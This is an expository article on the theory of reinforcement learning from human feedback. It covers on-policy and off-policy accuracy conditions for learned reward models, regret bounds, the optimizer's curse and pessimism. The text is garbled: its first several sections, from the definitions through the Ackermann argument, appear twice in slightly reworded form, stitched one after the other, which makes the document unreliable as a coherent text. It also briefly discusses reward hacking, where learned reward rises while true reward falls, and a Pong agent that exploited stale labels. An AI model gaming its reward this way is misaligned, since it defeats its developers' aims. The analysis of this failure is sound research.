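# Off-policy and on-policy accuracy conditions in guarantees about learned reward models

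## Learned rewards, policies and the two kinds of accuracy condition

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring what it does. This score is the reward, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that earns more of it. A video game already has a score, but nobody knows how to write one down for most of what people want from a language model or a household robot. Developers therefore estimate it by collecting human judgements about examples of behaviour and fitting a model to those judgements. They then use the fitted model to score the system during training. The score that the developers care about is the *true reward*. The fitted model is a *reward model*, and the estimate it computes is the *learned reward*.

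A learned reward model always contains errors, and it matters a great deal which behaviours they affect. The model can be right about everything a system does today and badly wrong about something the system could do after more training. A proof that training on a learned reward produces a good system therefore has to assume that the reward model is accurate on some set of behaviours. An *on-policy* condition requires accuracy on the behaviour that the trained system actually shows. An *off-policy* condition requires accuracy on behaviour the system does not show, and in its strongest form covers everything the system could conceivably have done.

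### Policies and expected reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens:

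$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

One can treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the "state", as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Much of the theory instead treats the whole response as a single action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend this simplification in *The Importance of Online Data* by arguing that the state is just the tokens already written, so nothing outside the policy adds randomness between tokens. The problem is then a contextual bandit, in which the policy receives a prompt, picks one response and gets a reward, and the round ends. This setup fits robots and game players less well, because their actions change which situations they meet next.

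Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $r(x,y)$ the true reward and $\hat r(x,y)$ the learned one. A policy's true expected reward, and the value that the reward model assigns to the same policy, are

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)],\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

Developers want a high $J$. They can compute only $\hat J$.

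### From human comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to large neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices, collected in under an hour, without anyone having written a reward for backflips.

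The version for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and the outline of their procedure became standard. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate good responses that human labelers wrote to prompts. The result is the starting policy. In what follows, it is also the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, from which later training should not stray too far.

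Next came the comparisons. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. To turn comparisons into scores, the method relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

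$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimise

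$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The distribution of prompts and responses behind these comparisons is the *training distribution*.

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues chose a level by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. This choice matters below.

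The Bradley–Terry model is also an idealisation. It excludes circular preferences, in which a labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. Real people still do, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. In the InstructGPT data, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, so the learned reward is a noisy guide even on the kind of responses it was trained on.

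In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

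$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the policies agree. If the reference policy gives some response one time in a hundred and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much learned reward the policy must gain to offset each unit of divergence. The divergence is an average over the new policy's responses, so estimating the penalty requires sampling from that policy. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats reward hacking as a problem that RLHF can never fully remove, because the signal it optimises is itself a learned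 model.

### The two conditions

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$ for the policy that training produces and the developers put to use, and $\Pi$ for the set of policies that training could have produced. The on-policy condition, with error tolerance $\varepsilon$, is

$$\big|\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The off-policy condition, in its strongest form, is

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

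Weaker off-policy conditions replace "every policy" with a smaller set, sometimes a single policy that nobody runs. The gap inside the bars is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)]$. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that including the KL penalty does not change this gap, because the same penalty appears in both values and cancels.

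The on-policy condition can hold when the off-policy condition fails by a wide margin. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third 0.9. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two has a true value and a learned value of 0.55, so the on-policy condition holds for it with zero error. The off-policy condition fails for any tolerance below 0.8, because one of the available policies always gives the third response. Unrestrained optimisation of the learned reward would select that policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$, and the on-policy condition would then fail too.

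The on-policy condition is more demanding than it looks, because the single policy it concerns is a product of the learned reward and nobody can identify it before training ends. Evaluating a policy on a finite sample of prompts raises a related difficulty. Tang and colleagues prove one bound for a policy fixed before anyone draws the evaluation prompts, and another for a policy that the developers choose after seeing the results. The second bound has to hold for all possible choices simultaneously. This loosens the part of the bound due to evaluation noise only slightly, since picking one of $M$ saved versions of the model adds a $\log M$ term under a square root that also contains the sample size, which developers can increase. The reward model's error does not shrink with more evaluation prompts. In both bounds it is multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves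 away from the training distribution.

The off-policy condition is demanding. With a single prompt and no restriction on policies, it requires accuracy on every possible response, since for each response there is a policy that always gives it. With many prompts, it tolerates large errors on rare prompts but little else. The summaries in the experiments of Song and colleagues run to at most 53 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{249}$ texts of that length. No labeling budget could cover more than a tiny fraction of these texts, so accuracy on most of them has to come from generalisation. Song and colleagues call a guarantee of accuracy at every point unrealistic, and regard average accuracy on the training distribution as the best that supervised learning can offer. That is a third condition, which matches the on-policy condition only if the policy that runs behaves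 like the policies that produced the training data.

### Three things called "on-policy"

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe where an algorithm gets its samples. This established meaning predates the terms' use for reward models and causes confusion. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the target policy, which the algorithm is improving, from the behaviour policy, which acts in the world and generates the data. The two policies are the same in on-policy learning but differ in off-policy learning. Off-policy learning therefore lets a robot learn from human demonstrations or an older controller, though it is usually less stable. Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to language models: training is on-policy when the model learns from responses it has just generated, and off-policy when the responses come from elsewhere. They distinguish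 this from online versus offline learning, which depends on whether new data keep arriving during training.

Even in this sense, the boundary is a little blurred in practice. Large training systems generate responses with one copy of the model while updating another in a separate process, and the two copies tend to differ slightly. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this mismatch as inevitable and corrects for it by reweighting each response according to how probable it is under each copy.

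Human judges can label responses from different policies. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training, on clips of the current policy's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Where a theorem needs the learned reward to be accurate is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the theorem guarantees and how it is proved. An algorithm can sample from its current policy, and even collect labels on those samples, while the proof of its guarantee refers to a policy that never generated a response.

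This distinction matters when developers train against a frozen reward model, as they commonly do. They collect comparisons once, on responses from the starting policy, fit the reward model, and leave it unchanged while the policy trains. This is on-policy learning by the textbook definition, since each update uses fresh responses from the current policy. But no human has judged those responses, and their scores come from a model that learned from an earlier policy's output.

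Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what goes wrong. Call the starting policy $\pi_1$ and the policy at a later update $\pi_i$. Let $\hat r_1$ be the reward model that best fits human choices between responses from $\pi_1$, and $\hat r_i$ the one that best fits choices between responses from $\pi_i$. Each update needs $\hat r_i$ and gets $\hat r_1$. If $L_i$ measures how badly a reward model predicts human choices on responses from $\pi_i$, then by definition

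$$L_i(\hat r_1)\ge L_i(\hat r_i),$$

and the two sides typically match only at the first update, when $\pi_i$ still equals $\pi_1$. Collecting more comparisons from $\pi_1$ does not close the gap, because $\hat r_1$ is already the best fit with unlimited data.

The argument depends on the premise that no setting of the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, a model trained on unlimited data would be right on both sets of responses. Otherwise, training trades accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and it favours the responses that appear most often in the data. I see no reason to doubt the premise for real reward models. Even if it were false, real data are finite, so responses that $\pi_1$ rarely gives would get almost no labels.

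## Learned rewards, policies and the two kinds of accuracy condition

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and shifting it towards behaviour that scores higher. The score is the reward. A video game already has a score, but nobody knows how to write one down for most of what people want from a language model or a household robot, so developers estimate it. They collect human judgements about examples of behaviour, fit a model to those judgements, and train the system against the fitted model. The score developers care about is the *true reward*. The fitted estimate is the *learned reward*, and the model that computes it is a reward model.

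A learned reward model always contains errors, and their effect depends greatly on which behaviours it misjudges. The model can be right about everything a system does today and badly wrong about something the system could do after more training. Any proof that training on a learned reward produces a good system therefore has to assume that the reward model is accurate on some set of behaviours. An *on-policy* condition requires accuracy on the behaviour that the trained system shows. An *off-policy* condition requires accuracy on behaviour that the system does not show and, in its strongest form, on everything the system could have done.

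### Policies and expected reward

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens:

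$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. Much of the theory instead treats the whole response as a single action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, justify this simplification by noting that the state is just the tokens already written, so each chosen token fully determines the next state. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, in which a prompt arrives, the policy picks one response, a reward follows, and the round ends. This model fits robots and game players less well because their actions change which states they encounter next.

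Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $r(x,y)$ the true reward and $\hat r(x,y)$ the learned one. A policy's true expected reward, and the value that the reward model assigns to the same policy, are

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)],\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

Developers want a high $J$, but the quantity they can estimate cheaply is $\hat J$.

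### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this approach up to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, made in under an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

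The version for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and the outline of their procedure became standard. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which human labellers wrote good responses to prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model is both the starting policy and the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, from which later training should not stray too far.

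Next came the comparisons. Labellers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. To turn comparisons into scores, the method relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

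$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimise

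$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The distribution of prompts and responses behind these comparisons is the *training distribution*.

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues chose a level by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Because comparisons leave the level undetermined, they limit what a theorem can guarantee.

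The Bradley–Terry model is also an idealisation. It excludes circular preferences, in which a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that labellers almost never choose the worse option when the other is far better. Real people still make such mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. So the learned reward is noisy even on the kind of responses it was trained on.

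In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

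$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the policies agree. If the reference policy gives some response one time in a hundred and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much learned reward the policy must gain to offset each unit of divergence. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks RLHF can never fully solve this problem, since its reward signal is itself a learned model.

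### The two conditions

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$ for the policy that training produces and the developers put to use, and $\Pi$ for the set of policies that training could have produced. The on-policy condition, with error tolerance $\varepsilon$, is

$$\big|\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The off-policy condition, in its strongest form, is

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

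The gap inside the bars is the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)]$. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that including the KL penalty doesn't change this gap, because the same penalty appears in both values and cancels. Weaker off-policy conditions replace "every policy" with a smaller set, sometimes a single policy that nobody runs.

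The on-policy condition can hold exactly while the off-policy condition fails by a wide margin. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third 0.9. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two has a true value and a learned value of 0.55, so the on-policy condition holds for it with zero error. The off-policy condition fails for any tolerance below 0.8, because one of the available policies always gives the third response. Unrestrained optimisation of the learned reward would select that policy, which would then become $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$, and the on-policy condition would fail too.

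The on-policy condition is therefore stronger than it looks, because the single policy it concerns is a product of the learned reward and can't be identified until training ends. A related difficulty arises when developers evaluate a policy on a finite sample of prompts. Tang and colleagues prove one bound for a policy fixed before the evaluation prompts are drawn, and another for a policy that developers choose after seeing the results. The second bound has to hold for all possible choices simultaneously. This increases the evaluation noise term only slightly, since choosing among $M$ saved versions of the model adds a term $\log M$ under a square root, divided by a sample size that developers can increase. The reward model's error does not shrink with more evaluation prompts. Both bounds multiply it by a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves away from the training distribution.

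With a single prompt and no restriction on policies, the off-policy condition requires the learned reward to be accurate on every possible response, since for each response there is a policy that always gives it. The summaries in Song and colleagues' experiments are at most 53 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{249}$ texts of that length. Only a tiny fraction of these could be labelled, so accuracy on most of them would have to come from generalisation. Song and colleagues call a guarantee of accuracy at every point unrealistic, and regard average accuracy on the training distribution as the best that supervised learning can offer. That average supports the on-policy condition only to the extent that $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$ behaves like the policies that produced the training data.

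### Three things called "on-policy"

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" have an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where they describe the source of an algorithm's samples. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the target policy, which the algorithm is improving, from the behaviour policy, which acts in the world and generates the data. The two policies are the same in on-policy learning but differ in off-policy learning. Off-policy learning therefore lets a robot learn from human demonstrations or an older controller, though it is usually less stable. Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, calling training on-policy when the model learns from responses it has just generated and off-policy when the responses come from elsewhere. They treat this as separate from the distinction between online and offline learning, which depends on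 whether new data keep arriving during training.

Even in this sense, the boundary is a little blurred in practice, because the copy of a model that generates responses tends to differ slightly from the copy that learns from them. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) treats this mismatch as inevitable in practical systems and describes the usual correction, which reweights each response using the probabilities that the two copies assign to it.

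Methods also differ in which policies produce the responses that human judges label. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training, on clips of the current policy's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Neither choice determines where a theorem requires the learned reward to be accurate, which depends on what the theorem guarantees and how it is proved. An algorithm can sample from its current policy, and even collect labels on those samples, while the proof of its guarantee refers to a policy that never generated a response.

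The difference between these meanings is most confusing when a policy is trained against a frozen reward model. Developers collect comparisons once, on responses from the starting policy, fit the reward model to them, and leave it unchanged while the policy trains. By the textbook definition this is on-policy learning, since each update uses fresh responses from the current policy. But no human has judged those responses, and their scores come from a model that learned from an earlier policy's output.

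Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what goes wrong. Call the starting policy $\pi_1$ and the policy at a later update $\pi_i$. Let $\hat r_1$ be the reward model that best fits human choices between responses from $\pi_1$, and $\hat r_i$ the one that best fits choices between responses from $\pi_i$. Each update needs $\hat r_i$ and gets $\hat r_1$. If $L_i$ measures how badly a reward model predicts human choices on responses from $\pi_i$, then by definition

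$$L_i(\hat r_1)\ge L_i(\hat r_i),$$

and the two sides typically match only at the first update, when $\pi_i$ still equals $\pi_1$. Collecting more comparisons from $\pi_1$ does not close the gap, because $\hat r_1$ is already the best fit with unlimited data.

The argument depends on the premise that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. With unlimited data, a model that could reproduce them would be right on both sets of responses. An imperfect model has to compromise, and the fit favours the responses that are common in the data. The premise seems safe for real reward models. Even if it were false, real data are finite, so responses that $\pi_1$ rarely gives would have few labels.

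Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy that illustrates the difference between samples and labels. They reweight each old comparison by how much more probable its two responses have become under the current policy, then refit the reward model on the reweighted data. Reinforcement learning has long used such weights to correct the policy update, but here the policy updates were already on-policy, and the weights correct the reward model instead.

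Christiano and colleagues had encountered the problem in 2017, when they tried gathering all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The agent learned from its own play throughout training, so only the labels were out of date.

### Why guarantees are relative to a comparator policy

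Comparisons cannot support a theorem of the form "the trained policy has a true expected reward of at least 0.7", because 0.7 has no meaning until someone fixes the zero of the reward, and the data fit every choice of zero equally well. This ambiguity also weakens the on-policy condition when it stands alone. For any single policy, there is a constant that makes $\hat J$ equal to $J$ exactly when added to the learned reward, but comparison data cannot show whether the developers have found it.

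Differences in expected reward between policies avoid this problem. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount, because all policies are evaluated on the same prompts. Differences are also easier to interpret when the reward has a natural scale, such as the share of tasks solved. A score of 0.7 is excellent if the best attainable score is 0.72 but poor if it is 0.99.

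Theorems therefore bound the *regret*, the true expected reward of some *comparator policy* minus that of the policy that runs:

$$\mathrm{Regret}=J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}}).$$

The number depends heavily on the comparator and can be negative when the comparator is weak. Human evaluation results also depend on the comparator. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

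The most ambitious comparator is the best policy. Many papers on RLHF define "best" after subtracting the KL penalty from $J$, so their comparator is the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer this version because a policy that only maximises reward can be useless. For example, a model that maximises a safety score tends to refuse every question. The least ambitious comparator is the reference policy itself, and a theorem that uses it guarantees only that training did not make the policy worse.

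The comparator also affects how much a theorem must assume about the data. Some analyses require the data to cover what every policy would do. Others, including *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), require coverage of only the optimal policy, which is usually a much weaker assumption. But the optimal policy is still not the one that is deployed, and its true value is one of the two terms in the regret.

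## Why a proof asks about policies that were never run

Regret compares the true values of two policies, and developers can compute neither value. They can estimate learned values, and they know that training picked $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$ because its learned value was high. A proof has to derive a statement about true values from these facts about learned values, and that step depends on the reward model's errors.

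### The regret decomposition

Take the regret, then add and subtract the learned value of each policy:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})
&=\big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})\big]\\
&\quad+\big[\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big]\\
&\quad+\big[\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big].
\end{aligned}$$

This is an identity, because the added terms cancel. The top line on the right is the amount by which the reward model underestimates the comparator. The bottom line is the amount by which it overestimates the policy that runs. The middle line contains only learned values. If training found the policy in $\Pi$ with the highest learned value, and the comparator also belongs to $\Pi$, the middle line is at most zero. Dropping it leaves

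$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;\big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big].$$

Training a large model rarely reaches the exact maximum. If it stops $\eta$ short of the highest learned value, $\eta$ is added to the right-hand side. The same steps work for penalised values when the objective includes a KL penalty.

The unknown zero point of the learned reward does no harm here, because a constant added to every score cancels between the two errors.

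Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the version for problems with many steps, where estimation errors add up along the path each policy takes. They call the comparator's term "intrinsic uncertainty" and the chosen policy's term "spurious correlation". The chosen policy is correlated with the estimation errors because both come from the same data, and the errors tend to overstate its value. The best policy doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the environment and not on the data the developers collected.

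### The choice depends on the errors

The bound mentions only two policies, but a proof has to cover others because one of the two, $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$, is unknown until training ends. Errors in the labels tend to average out for a policy fixed in advance. But training searches for policies with high learned values, and a policy can have a high learned value because the reward model overestimates it.

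Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is the true value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. The effect is smaller when the options differ in value, but it doesn't disappear. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but it is still 0.54 too high on average. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22. The effect grows with the number of options. With thirty equal ones, the average excess is about two standard deviations, and for a large number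 $M$ it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln M}$.

When noise is the only cause of bias in the estimate for the chosen option, estimating that option again from an independent sample gives a result that is right on average. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that fresh data do not remove the bias when the model has a systematic error. In their example, the decision is a dose between 0 and 1. If the peak is at a dose of 0.99, the true outcome rises in a straight line to 1 at that dose, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over all doses, fits very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. But its highest prediction is 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is zero. Fitting the model to a second sample produces the same line and the same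 wrong prediction.

A proof that has to hold before training starts therefore replaces the error of the unknown policy with the largest error of any policy that training could choose:

$$\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\;\le\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big(\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big).$$

This is the off-policy condition, or at least the half of it that concerns overestimates.

Part of this demand comes from the method of proof, and part of it is unavoidable. Consider a policy whose true value is $\Delta$ below the comparator's. Training can prefer it to the comparator only if its learned value is at least as high, which requires

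$$\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]+\big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}})\big]\;\ge\;\Delta.$$

A reward model can keep regret below $\varepsilon$ without being accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere. It can overrate a terrible policy by a lot, as long as the error is smaller than the gap between that policy's true value and the comparator's. It can also be badly wrong about policies that are nearly as good as the comparator, because choosing one of those does little harm. But it must rank every bad policy below some acceptable one, because an exact optimiser will choose a bad policy if its learned value is the highest, however accurate the reward model is elsewhere.

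### Overestimates and underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the result in a general form. Their Theorem 1 covers any set of options, any true objective and any stand-in that someone maximises in its place. Applied to policies, with $\pi^*$ as the truly best one, it reads

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\le\inf_{\pi}\Big(\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]+\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]\Big)+\sup_{\pi}\big(\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big).$$

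The infimum is the smallest value that the large bracket can take as $\pi$ varies. One policy is enough to make it small, provided that this policy is nearly optimal and the reward model doesn't underrate it much. This need not be the best policy, whose learned value can be far too low. The supremum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so it is small only if the reward model overrates no policy by much. The bound can therefore stay small even if the reward model underrates many policies, but a single large overestimate can make it large. Buckman and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction methods don't account for this asymmetry, since a standard training loss penalises a score that is too high in the same way as one that is too low.

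The infimum has a simpler form. The two parts inside the large bracket add up to $J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)$, which is smallest for the policy with the highest learned value, and that policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{run}}$. Until the supremum comes in, the argument loses nothing:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\big].$$

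If the on-policy condition holds exactly, the second bracket is zero, and the regret equals the gap between the best true value and the highest learned value. Developers who measured the true value of their own policy would know the second bracket but not the first, because the first contains the value of a policy they may never have run. To bound the first bracket, they need some assurance that the reward model hasn't underrated all the good policies.

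No better bound is possible in terms of these two quantities alone. Suppose one option is worth 0 and another 1, and the stand-in scores both as 1. If the tie is broken in favor of the worthless option, the regret is 1, the infimum is 0 and the supremum is 1. (The paper's appendix breaks the tie the other way, which must be a slip, since the regret would then be zero.) The paper's later theorems replace these errors with amounts of uncertainty computable from a dataset, and show how a pessimistic algorithm shrinks the supremum.

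### Three actions, two errors

A numerical example with one situation and three actions shows the asymmetry. The policy that produced the training data mostly plays $a$, and two reward models each make one mistake.

| Action | Probability in the data | True reward | Learned reward if the model overrates $c$ | Learned reward if the model underrates $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
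| $b$ | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $c$ | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model that overrates $c$ has a mean absolute error of only $0.001\times 1=0.001$ on its training distribution. The mistake could easily arise because a sample of 1,000 labelled actions contains $c$ once on average and misses it altogether 37% of the time, so the score for $c$ can rest on one label or none. After optimisation, the trained policy always plays $c$ and earns nothing, while the best policy would earn 0.8, so the regret is 0.8. The data policy earned about 0.62 before optimisation. Theorem 1 gives the regret exactly, since the infimum is $0.8-1=-0.2$ and the supremum is 1, which add up to 0.8.

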